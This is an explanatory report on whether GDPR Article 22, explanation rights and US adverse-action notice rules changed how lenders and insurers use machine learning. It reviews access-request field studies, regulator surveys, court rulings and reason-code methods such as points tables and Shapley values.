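# Did Explanation and Automated-Decision Rules Change Deployed Machine Learning?

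## What do the rules require, and what would count as a change?

Automated decision-making means letting software decide something about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, cancel a contract or offer a job interview. The main European Union rule on it is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018 and limits decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to tell people that they make such decisions and to describe the logic behind them. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Newer laws in some places require bias audits or public registers of the systems in use.

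Lawyers have written at length about what these provisions mean, but researchers know much less about what the provisions changed inside banks, employers and public offices. Many of these organizations now use machine learning, which is software that derives its scoring formula from past cases. To look for a change, we first need to know which rule applies to which part of a system, and a single loan application can show this.

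### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies on a bank's website to borrow €5,000. She enters her income, rent and job, and the bank adds a record from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's payment histories. A model turns this data into a score of 580 out of 1,000. The bank's threshold is 600, so the website shows her a refusal a few seconds later. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press guide, describes the same process, in which a model turns data into a score and a threshold turns the score into an outcome.

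Article 13 requires the bank to inform her when it collects the data she types into the form. Article 14 covers the bureau's record. It sets its own deadlines and also requires the bank to tell her the source of the data. The GDPR calls the scoring step profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates something personal about her, in this case her economic situation and reliability. Profiling is lawful if the bank has a legal basis for it and follows the regulation's general principles, such as keeping data accurate and collecting no more than it needs.

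Article 22 comes in at the threshold. Europe's data protection authorities, the national regulators that enforce the GDPR, gave their reading of it in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which they revised in February 2018, and they used an online loan to draw the line. If an employee decides on the loan with the score on the desk, the bank is profiling, and Article 22 does not apply. If the algorithm decides and the system delivers the answer without any prior and meaningful assessment by a person, it does. (A bureau's score can itself be the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case in December 2023.)

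After a refusal, the applicant can send the bank an access request under Article 15 for her data and the logic of the decision. She may also be able to demand that a person review her case, depending on how the bank justified automating the decision.

### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. It applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or denying someone child benefit has a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Disputes over a lender's decisions are therefore nearly always about whether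 the processing was solely automated.

A solely automated decision remains lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. In its guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party interpreted "necessary" narrowly, so automation does not qualify if another effective and less intrusive method exists. But the guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to make a shortlist, so volume alone can be enough to justify automation. A bank with a busy website will make the same case, or it will ask for consent on the application form. In ordinary lending, Article 22 therefore works more as a condition on automation than as a ban.

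Under Article 22(3), a firm that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision must at least let people obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the automation, the statute itself must contain suitable protections. Article 22(4) allows these decisions to use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

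The rules described so far depend on whether a human took part in the decision. The Article 29 Working Party wrote that a firm cannot avoid them by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. The firm should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for such systems.

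This guidance is sensible but hard to test, because it sets no minimum time per case and no minimum override rate (the share of automated results that reviewers change). A reviewer who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 may be approving its results without checking them, or may be properly checking a good model. The Working Party was also an advisory body, although its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines on the day the GDPR took effect. The guidelines also state openly that a firm that cannot rely on any exception may raise the level of human intervention until its process is no longer fully automated. The firm could do this by appointing a reviewer with real power, or it could engage in scope avoidance, which is arranging or describing a system so that a rule does not apply to it.

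### What the bank must tell the applicant

For decisions under Article 22, the bank must tell the applicant that it uses automated decision-making, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences for the applicant. Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to provide this information without being asked, and Article 15 lets the applicant request it.

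The phrase about logic has caused the most trouble. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of a lender that rejects a loan application. The lender explains the main characteristics it considered, where they came from and why they matter. These include details from the application form, earlier account conduct including arrears, and public records of fraud or insolvency. The lender also says that it tests its scoring methods regularly and gives a contact for having the refusal reconsidered. The Working Party did not demand the algorithm or a mathematical account of it, but a firm cannot use complexity or trade secrets as a reason to withhold everything.

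The example does not include the reason this applicant was refused, and the guidelines are inconsistent about whether it should. In one passage, the information should let a person understand the reasons for the decision. In another, Article 15 entitles people to general information, notably the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level", rather than to an explanation of a particular decision. On the second reading, the applicant could learn that arrears count heavily in the bank's model but not whether they led to her refusal. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals are not binding. The Court of Justice narrowed the gap between the two readings in February 2025, when, as Rijo reports, it required firms to explain the procedure and principles they had actually applied.

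The specific duty to explain the logic covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. For all other decisions, the regulators call explaining the logic good practice, though general duties of fairness and transparency still apply. A bank that has a loan officer review the score before refusing a loan therefore avoids both the Article 22 restriction and the specific duty to explain.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to send the customer an adverse action notice. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application, and the notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Lenders usually give the reasons as reason codes, which are short standard phrases naming the factors that lowered the score. The duty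 applies whether a clerk or a model made the decision, so adding a human reviewer does not remove it. However, the Act does not restrict automation or give refused applicants a right to have a person reconsider. If refused in Ohio, the woman in the example would therefore receive a short list of reasons, while in Austria she would receive a description of the scoring system and could ask for a person to reconsider.

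### A prohibition or a right?

The European approach is older than the GDPR. A French data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. At France's insistence, the EU put a wider version into Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to such decisions. A directive leaves the details to national parliaments, so national laws differed. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, list Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland as countries that adopted a general prohibition. The United Kingdom gave people a right to object, and Italy combined the two approaches.

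The ambiguity carried over into Article 22, and it affects what firms must do. If Article 22(1) is a prohibition, a firm that automates outside the three exceptions breaks the law with its first decision, and a regulator can fine it even if no one complains or is harmed. If it is a right that people must invoke, the firm may automate freely and needs only a manual procedure for those who object.

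The Article 29 Working Party and most scholars read Article 22(1) as a prohibition. Their best argument is the exception for consent, which would be unnecessary if Article 22(1) were only a right to object, because a person content with an automated decision could simply not object. Thouvenin and colleagues accept that this argument is strong but still read the provision as a right to object. It uses the word "right" in the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, and it appears in a chapter on the rights of data subjects. They also point out that Articles 13 and 14 require firms to disclose automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)", which would be odd if Article 22(1) prohibited those decisions. If the legislature had meant a ban with exceptions, they argue, it should have referred to the exceptions in Article 22(2). Both sides have good arguments, most likely because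 the provisions are poorly drafted, which Thouvenin and colleagues themselves complain about.

By 2022, however, one Austrian and two Dutch courts had called Article 22 a prohibition without explaining why, and the Court of Justice described it the same way in the SCHUFA judgment. The European Commission has since tried to rewrite the article as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft circulating among the member states appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU announced the governments' agreed position in a press release of 21 October, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the wording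 could still change.

The effects to expect depend on whether the rule is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. A prohibition should have changed systems by May 2018, before any customer wrote in. A right would affect only the cases of people who used it, so if few did, it would be legal for systems to stay unchanged.

### Four outcomes

A bank can respond to the rules in several places, so whether they worked is too vague a question to answer. We therefore distinguish four outcomes.

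A model counts as different if the lender changed the calculation. The lender might have dropped an input it could not justify, chosen a points table over a more accurate method that no one can follow, or decided not to use machine learning.

A review process counts as changed if people now review decisions that nobody reviewed before, or if existing reviewers gained the authority, information and time to change results, but not if someone only received a new job title.

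Different information means that applicants learn something new from a notice, a refusal letter or the reply to an access request. The quality of that information also matters, because even a paragraph of generalities would count as new.

Decisions are different if some people get a loan, a job or a benefit that the old system would have refused them, or are refused one that it would have granted.

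None of these changes guarantees another. A bank can rewrite its privacy notice without changing its model, or hire reviewers who confirm every score. It might switch to a simpler model and still refuse the same applicants, because the old and new scores rank nearly everyone alike. Formal compliance means satisfying a rule on paper without changing the system or its decisions. Distinguishing it from real change takes evidence about the model, the reviewers or the decisions, which is much scarcer than evidence about documents.

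### Which evidence deserves weight

The best evidence would be a lender's records from before and after a rule took effect, compared with those of similar lenders the rule didn't cover. Such records could show all four outcomes, but researchers rarely get them.

In a field test, a researcher sends real access requests, or observes a system from outside, and records what happens. This method reveals gaps between what an organisation declares and what it does. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, a systematic review by Li, Li and colleagues (2023), cites a cookie-banner study that crawled 22,949 European websites and found 141 cases in which the site had registered consent although the user had given none, which a survey of website owners would not have found. But a field test can record only what an organisation shows to outsiders, which for a bank is the letter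 it sends.

Court and regulatory records can go deeper, since a judge or an authority can compel a firm to describe its system. They are reliable about the firm in question but provide almost no evidence of how common its practice is, because disputes are not a random sample. Surveys reach many firms but depend on respondents' candour. When Polish public offices answered questions on the GDPR, about 80 per cent of the districts confirmed that they complied in general, which is an easy claim to make. A Czech survey on the cost and scope of compliance projects drew replies from under 15 per cent of the organisations approached, and those that replied may well be the better prepared. Firms' unprompted statements rank last and are useful mainly when they run against the firm's interest, for example when a firm admits that reviewers almost never change a score.

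Even with good data, showing that Article 22 changed lending would require knowing what lenders would have done without it. The GDPR applied to every lender in the EU on the same day, so there was no unaffected group of EU banks for comparison. It is also unclear when any effect would have begun, since the legislature adopted the text in April 2016 and firms had two years to prepare. Other things changed in the same period, including the cost of machine learning and the share of customers applying online, and either could have changed models or refusal rates regardless of the law.

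Comparing Europe with other regions helps only if European rules don't affect practice elsewhere, but they sometimes do. Studies of website tracking found that cookies declined for European users after the GDPR and, to a lesser degree, for Americans. If global firms change their systems everywhere, a comparison with the United States will understate the effect. Differences between national laws under the 1995 directive allow another comparison. Before 2018, Germany already had a prohibition while the United Kingdom had only a right to object, so if a ban matters, British practice should have changed more. Testing this requires lenders' internal data from both countries.

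Lenders hold the data. A refused applicant sees her own outcome, but not her score, the threshold, the earlier version of the model or the thousands of other files that would show whether a reviewer ever disagrees with it. A firm's cooperation makes a large difference. In one of the stronger studies in the review by Li and colleagues, a telecom company let researchers run a consent experiment with 33,629 client households. A lender has less reason to cooperate, because opening its files could expose discrimination or a breach of Article 22.

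### What researchers had found by 2022

Li and colleagues tried to collect all the empirical research on EU data protection law from 1995 to March 2022. Their database searches returned 380 papers. At least two people screened each one, and they kept peer-reviewed work based on first-hand or official data. They sorted the results into four groups: how people perceive the law, whether its mechanisms work as intended, its wider economic impact, and what its vaguer concepts mean in practice.

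They found little or no work that measured the GDPR against its own stated objectives. Researchers had tended to study topics where data were easy to get. Many studied privacy policies and cookie banners because these are public. The right of access had received more attention than all the other individual rights combined, partly because anyone can send a request. Most studies relied on self-reported or publicly available data, and several of the regulation's mechanisms had never been studied empirically.

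The review describes only two studies of automated decisions. One sent requests to the operators of 43 news recommender systems, which pick articles for readers. The other asked seven Swedish home insurers, which held 90 to 95 per cent of the market, for meaningful information about how they set premiums. The insurance requests relied on Article 15 rather than Article 22, and the premiums may not have involved solely automated decisions. Neither study concerned credit or hiring, the two examples in the GDPR's preamble.

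The review covered only work in English, although the subject has large German, French and Dutch literatures, and it excluded preprints and reports by regulators and campaign groups. It surely missed some evidence on automated decisions as a result. Still, its search of nearly three decades of scholarship found two studies on the subject, and both measured the information people received. It found nothing on models, reviewers or decisions. The imbalance arises because researchers can request information from a company by letter or email, but need the company's permission to examine its model.

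## Did companies explain automated decisions when people asked?

Researchers have tested this part of the law by sending access requests to firms. Most firms replied, usually within a few weeks. They tended to list the data they used without explaining how it affected the result. The requests were sent between late 2018 and 2021, so the findings cover the GDPR's first three years, not compliance today. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice also made the duty to explain much clearer.

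### What home insurers told their customers

*An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (Dexe, Ledendal and Franke, 2020), the study of seven Swedish home insurers that Li and colleagues included in their review, was the earliest of these tests. Between December 2018 and March 2019, one real customer of each company wrote to ask how it had set the premium. The letters cited Article 15(1)(h), the provision on the logic of automated decisions, and noted that it should apply if the pricing was automated and used personal data. The customers said they would accept either mathematical formulas or a description in words. They did not mention research, because a company might answer a researcher more carefully.

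The fastest insurer answered in about two hours and the slowest in two and a half months. The GDPR requires a reply without undue delay and within a month. A firm can take up to two more months over a complex request, but it must tell the person about the delay within the first month. The slowest insurer gave no such notice. Franke (2021) concluded that this insurer had broken the law in *Transparenta algoritmer i försäkringsbranschen*, a project report on transparent algorithms in insurance.

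No pricing factor appeared in all seven replies. Six insurers mentioned the customer's address, five mentioned age and four mentioned the household. Only one mentioned the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) and the insured amount, although Franke points out that any serious insurance pricing must include both. Only two insurers explained how any factor affected the price, and one of them was the company that took two and a half months to reply.

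Complicated technology does not seem to be the reason. Franke and his colleagues interviewed people at four Swedish insurers and found that the industry did not yet use AI in its core business. The companies probably set prices with conventional actuarial methods, which are much easier to describe than a large machine-learning model.

Dexe, Franke and colleagues then sent the same request to 19 insurers in four more countries between December 2020 and May 2021. *Explaining automated decision-making: a multinational study of the GDPR right to meaningful information* (2022) combines the results with the Swedish ones.

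| Country | Insurers asked | Share of market | Time to reply | Named a pricing factor | Explained a factor's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7 | 90–95% | 2 hours to 2.5 months | 7 | 2 |
| Denmark | 5 | 68% | 6 to 22 days | 5 | 2 |
| Finland | 4 | 72% | 4 to 23 days; one never replied | 3 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 45% | 4 to 44 days | 2 | 0 |
| Poland | 6 | 40–45% | 1 to about 6 weeks; one never replied | 4 | 0 |

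Of the 26 insurers, 21 named at least one factor, but only four explained how a factor affected the price, and none gave a complete account. A company's size, age and ownership made no visible difference. The researchers were confident of a breach in only three cases: the two insurers that never replied and a Swedish one that was slow to reply. That count is lenient, because two Polish companies and one Dutch company also took more than a month.

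The better replies connected a fact about the customer to the price. One Danish insurer said it charges less in neighbourhoods where burglary is rare. Another listed the data it held on the customer, such as a household of two and a hard roof, along with the exact price reductions. A Swedish insurer wrote that young people and residents of high-risk areas may pay more, while long-standing customers with no claims may pay less.

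A Polish insurer replied only that it used its current tariff and that the details were secret. A Danish company also withheld its formulas as trade secrets, citing Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not mention trade secrets. A Swedish company gave a more typical reply. It listed the customer's address, household, age, years with the company and past claims, described how insurance spreads risk across many people, and declined to give the formulas. The customer could tell which data mattered but not which of them had made the policy expensive.

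Each company received only one request, so the researchers could not tell whether it answered everyone in the same way. A small German study, *Evaluating GDPR right to information implementation in automated insurance decisions* (2025), suggests that some companies do not. Twelve customers of 11 household insurers sent identically worded requests in spring 2021. Two of them had the same insurer, but one received a list of pricing factors and the other received an outline of the calculation, in which the insurer sets a contribution for each insured risk based on the local tariff zone, multiplies it by the living space, subtracts discounts and adds tax.

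The German replies varied just as much between companies. One insurer listed all the factors it used, with weights, so its customer could see what might lower the premium. Another sent a form asking for consent to advertising. A third never answered, and when the customer telephoned after two months, he or she learned that no employee read the data protection mailbox.

### Did the law require these answers?

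These samples are small, and the researchers found most of the volunteers among colleagues and acquaintances. They chose home insurance partly because it involves little sensitive data, so the results may not apply to health insurance or loans. The most serious doubt is whether the insurers had to give their customers an explanation at all.

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to know about automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)" and, "at least in those cases", to receive meaningful information about the logic. The duty can be read narrowly, as covering only decisions that fall under Article 22, or broadly, as covering automated decisions in general, with Article 22 just an example. Dexe, Franke and colleagues found that the English text favours the narrow reading, while the Swedish text, which lacks a comma, leans towards the broad one, as do the Polish and Finnish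 versions. All the language versions are equally authoritative. The Swedish researchers had assumed the broad reading when they wrote their letter, and noticed the alternative only when they began working with colleagues abroad.

If the narrow reading is right, many of the premiums probably needed no explanation, because their effect on the customer was not serious enough for Article 22. Some insurers also denied making solely automated decisions. One Finnish company argued that a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said that an insurance officer takes part in the calculation and has the final say, and a Polish company described its software as merely supportive. The researchers had no access to the companies' systems, so they could not check whether these statements were true or were attempts to avoid Article 22.

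The insurance studies are therefore good evidence of what customers learned, but they don't reliably measure how many companies broke the law. Some insurers may even have told their customers more than the law required.

### One hundred organisations in Germany

In the largest test, *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, Wulf and Seizov (2022) asked 100 companies and public bodies operating in Germany about the nature, extent and consequences of any AI, algorithms or automated decisions they used on the person asking. The sample included 21 online retailers, 15 financial firms, nine public bodies and six insurers. It was a convenience sample, because the researchers and their colleagues wrote to organisations where they already had accounts or had bought something. The researchers submitted the paper in September 2021, so the replies are at least five years old.

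Organisations took 23 days on average to give a final answer, though half took 12 days or less. Sixty-four provided the information after the first message, while 15 needed an exchange of four to eight messages. Often these organisations had overlooked the question about AI and sent their standard reply to access requests. Almost a third of the sample copied their privacy policy or referred to it.

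Wulf and Seizov judged 57 of the replies clear and sufficient under the GDPR's general standard for communicating with people. They also graded how well the replies explained automated processing, and only 18 fully covered its extent, type, mathematical method and consequences. Another 45 mentioned automated processing without explaining it fully, six were opaque, and 31 reported that the organisation made no automated decisions.

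The 18 per cent figure is not a compliance rate, because many of the organisations may have had no duty to explain any logic. If the 31 denials were accurate, those organisations had no logic to explain, and the share among the rest rises to about a quarter. The question was also much broader than Article 22. Of the 66 organisations that reported some automated processing, only about 17 mentioned automated decision-making. The others described uses such as product improvement, cookies and profiling, which often carry no specific duty to explain the logic.

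Companies' denials that they use automated processing are hard to assess. Among eight airlines and a frequent-flyer programme, two airlines reported no automated processing, Ryanair described software that assigns seats to keep the aircraft balanced, and Lufthansa mentioned credit checks and fraud detection. Wulf and Seizov concluded that companies in the same industry probably use similar systems and that many under-reported them. This is plausible, but they inferred it from how the industry works and did not examine any systems. A company can also overstate its automation. When drivers sued Uber for access to their data, Uber convinced an Amsterdam court that people took part in decisions that its privacy statement described as fully automatic.

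Twenty-two organisations reported using automated credit checks, the closest case to the loan application in the previous section. Twelve gave no details of the method, and nine referred only to a mathematical and statistical procedure. Only Mister Spex, an online optician that checks customers who want to pay by invoice or bank transfer, gave more detail. It said it used logistic regression, a standard formula that turns several facts into a probability, with address and past payment behaviour as inputs. It added that the behaviour of similar customers also affects the estimate. Some of the firms that declined to give details cited a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit bureau SCHUFA keep its scoring method secret.

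Facebook never replied, and the least helpful replies from other companies gave the customer almost no usable information. The gaming platform Steam answered that it processes data only when a customer uses a feature that requires it. When asked to clarify, its support team suggested opening the program on the game library instead of the shop to avoid recommendations.

Few people outside research seem to send such requests. Wulf and Seizov also surveyed 835 people in Britain and found that about 90 per cent had never used their right to ask what a company does with their data. Most of those people had felt no need to, and the rest did not know they could. Yet nearly 80 per cent of respondents wanted to know at least the basic logic of any algorithm that made decisions about them. A firm that explains its decisions poorly will therefore hear few complaints, even if most of its customers want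 better explanations.

### What regulators saw

In *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) of Leiden University covered far more countries but sent no access requests to companies. Between December 2020 and July 2021, they surveyed the data protection authorities of all 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and 21 replied. They also interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands.

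Authorities were asked what firms generally hand over when a request concerns automated decisions. All 12 that answered said people receive the data they had provided themselves. Seven of the ten that answered the question about how the algorithm works said firms do not describe it. None had seen firms provide computer code. On consequences, only one of eight authorities said firms list the advantages and disadvantages for the person.

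The authorities themselves expected more. When Custers and Heijne asked them what information is essential, 69 per cent of those that answered included a description of how the algorithm works. It is odd that the figure was not close to 100, since the law already requires meaningful information about the logic of Article 22 decisions.

The survey had wide coverage, but the authorities had little evidence about how companies replied to requests. They mostly learn about replies from complaints, and a person who receives an incomplete answer may not realise that anything is missing. Only two authorities could cite a complaint about automated decisions, and each cited one case. In the Spanish case, a man had applied to CaixaBank Payments for a credit card, been refused, and asked for his data. The authority found that the company had not told him about the automated system or its logic, and ordered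 it to give a complete answer. The finding that seven out of ten authorities saw no explanations therefore summarises informed impressions and cannot support an estimate for companies across Europe.

Ten authorities had seen firms cite trade secrets or intellectual property to resist access requests. The French authority noted that some firms did so without explaining how disclosure would harm them, and said that a firm must give reasons for refusing. But customers refused on these grounds still had no practical way to check whether the secret was real.

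### What the Court of Justice now requires

The Court of Justice addressed both vague explanations and trade secrets in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment nor adequately justified withholding it. The customer then tried to enforce that decision, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice exactly what the company had to provide.

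The Court held that a firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, such as a credit profile. The person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how. A general description of credit scoring would not be enough. Handing over the algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough either, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a firm might tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, the bank that refused the loan in the previous section might tell the applicant that she would have reached the threshold without her two missed payments.

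Many of the earlier replies would not meet this standard if they concerned Article 22 decisions. A list of factors does not show how the firm used them, and a reference to a mathematical and statistical procedure explains even less. The German insurer that gave weights for its factors came much closer. But the judgment does not help customers whose insurers can show that their prices fall outside Article 22.

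Under the Court's ruling, a firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's protected data can no longer decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that particular case and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot settle the matter in advance, so the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. Firms can still keep their formulas confidential if the authority or court agrees.

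The Court left the Vienna court to apply the standard and determine what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The tests described here all took place before the judgment, so they cannot show whether companies' replies have improved since.

### What lawyers want from an explanation

A firm that wants to comply must still choose a form of explanation. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several forms of explanation for an invented case in which a bank's model refuses a customer a loan. The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees and is hard to follow. The researchers contacted about 30 experts on the GDPR and AI, received nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six people.

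Each expert saw three of four post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has been built. Every expert saw a chart of the factors that matter most across all customers, along with two of the other three explanations. One of those was a chart of how each factor had affected the individual customer's score. The other two showed what would have had to differ for the customer to get the loan. One gave examples of similar customers with a different result, and the other stated a rule.

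The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and doubted that an average bank customer could use them to contest a refusal. The general chart did worst, because it contained nothing about the individual. The experts preferred explanations of the particular decision, and several asked for plain text instead of charts. Their views hardly changed when the researchers told them that the model had wrongly classed the customer as high-risk.

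The examples of customers with a different result are the closest to what the Court suggested. A small majority thought these examples would help a customer contest the decision, but the experts did not think they would show whether it was lawful and fair. One expert said such an explanation seems great for making a customer happy, since it tells them how to improve their creditworthiness, but found that it did not help assess the risk of discrimination.

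Only six experts assessed this type of explanation, so the result is at most a hint. It does point to a practical difficulty, because a customer who wants the loan needs different information from one who suspects discrimination. For their case, State and colleagues also assumed that the bank's explanations described the model accurately, which a real customer cannot check.

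## Did the duty to give reasons change which models lenders use?

US lenders have had to tell refused applicants why they were refused since the 1970s, so American lending is a good place to look for effects of explanation duties on models. The duty changed some models, mostly in their details. Some lenders restrict how a model can use an input, or leave out inputs that are hard to describe, so that they can give accurate reasons. There is much less evidence that the duty changed which type of model lenders choose. That choice may also reflect bank supervisors' preference for models that people can understand, and the fact that the most common machine-learning models in lending predict well from the data lenders hold.

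### What a refusal notice must contain

Two federal laws govern the notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies when the lender relied on a credit report. If a credit score contributed to the refusal or to a higher price, the lender must also list the key factors that lowered the score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers anyone who takes adverse action because of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers.

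The rules require lenders to give accurate reasons, but not very detailed ones. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide the US nonprofit wrote with a group of banks, summarises them. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant scored too low or did not meet its internal standards. It must name factors that it considered or scored, including any that led to an automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy in the past two years. Regulators discourage giving more than four or five reasons because a longer list may overload people.

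Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence", one of the regulation's sample reasons, is enough if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The EU Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet judgment goes further and requires firms to show how they used the person's data.

These duties apply to the notice, so a lender may use any model as long as it can find out which factors led to each refusal. If it can't, it has to build a simpler model or find a tool that extracts the reasons from the complicated one.

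### The consumer bureau's guidance and its withdrawal

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how the duty applies to machine learning. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they decide with complex algorithms, and that they could not excuse a vague notice by saying the model was too opaque to explain. Its 2023 circular addressed the checklist of sample reasons that many lenders copy. According to the CFPB, ticking a box satisfies the law only if the reason is specific and was a principal reason for the decision.

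The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the bureau's interpretation of the duty to give reasons but not the duty itself, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes, none of which concerns the notice. The most important ends liability under the regulation for practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate.

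Lenders' advisers do not seem to have started interpreting the duty more loosely either. Nearly a year after the withdrawal, FinRegLab was still telling lenders not to pick the closest reason on the sample list if they had not used that factor.

Bank supervisors have added little on the subject. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI (announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework covers credit decisions, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that it sets no enforceable requirements and leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that banks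 still usually follow such guidance closely.

The campaign group Better Markets complained that the framework does not address AI models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). That is a fair criticism of the supervisors' priorities, although a bank that refuses someone without giving a clear reason still breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Some states are going further than the federal rules. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and to let them correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

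### Reason codes from a points table

The duty is easiest to meet with an interpretable model, one whose calculation a person can follow directly. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 200 for a loan, and an applicant scores 155. The lender can find her reason codes by subtracting her points for each factor from that factor's maximum and ranking the shortfalls.

| Factor | Maximum | Applicant | Shortfall from maximum | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall from that average |
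|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 120 | 70 | 50 | 110 | 40 |
| Card use | 90 | 30 | 60 | 55 | 25 |
| Length of record | 60 | 55 | 5 | 35 | none (20 above) |
| Total | 270 | 155 | 115 | 200 | 45 |

The applicant lost 60 points for her card use, so the notice lists it first. Payment history comes second, at 50 points. She lost only five points for length of record, so the lender would have little cause to call it a principal reason.

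The regulators' guidance also allows other methods. It suggests comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and it allows similar methods. FinRegLab reports that some lenders prefer the distance from the maximum because they don't have to recalculate it whenever they move the pass mark. The choice of method can change which reason comes first. The last two columns of the table compare the applicant with invented averages for people who just passed, and there payment history comes first. Both notices would be accurate, but the one based on distance from the maximum would encourage the applicant to pay down her cards, while the other would encourage her to stop missing payments.

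So a model that anyone can work through on paper shows every possible reason for a decision, but it does not settle which one is the main reason.

### When an input can raise or lower the score

The table is simple because each factor moves the score in only one direction. Lower card use, for example, always earns more points. But default risk may not always fall as card use falls. FinRegLab notes that people who use a moderate share of their credit limit may default less than both people who almost never borrow and people who have nearly reached their limit, which would make a graph of risk against card use U-shaped.

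Suppose the lender changes its table to reflect this. Someone who uses 20 per cent of her limit gets the full 90 points, someone who uses 95 per cent gets 30, and someone who never uses her cards gets 40. The subtraction still gives shortfalls of 60 and 50 for the last two people. But the standard phrase "credit use too high" would be false for the woman who doesn't use her cards, and acting on it could not improve her score. A neutral phrase such as "card use" would be true for both, but neither would know what to change.

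With a table, the lender can see the problem and write one phrase for each side of the U. This is harder with a machine-learning model, because the turning point may depend on the applicant's other data. Card use of 40 per cent might count against someone with a short credit record and in favour of someone with a long one.

Combinations of factors also make the subtraction ambiguous. Suppose an applicant loses 10 points for a late payment alone and 20 for heavy card use alone, but 60 for the two together. She would recover 40 points without the late payment and 50 without the heavy card use. These two effects add up to 90 points, although she lost only 60.

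Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the loss by averaging over the order in which the factors are added. The late payment removes 10 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added after heavy card use, so its share is 25. Heavy card use removes 20 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, so its share is 35. The two shares add up to the 60-point loss. FinRegLab reports that lenders increasingly use tools based on this method. These tools give post-hoc explanations, and researchers who tested such explanations found large differences in reliability.

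### A neural network built to produce reasons

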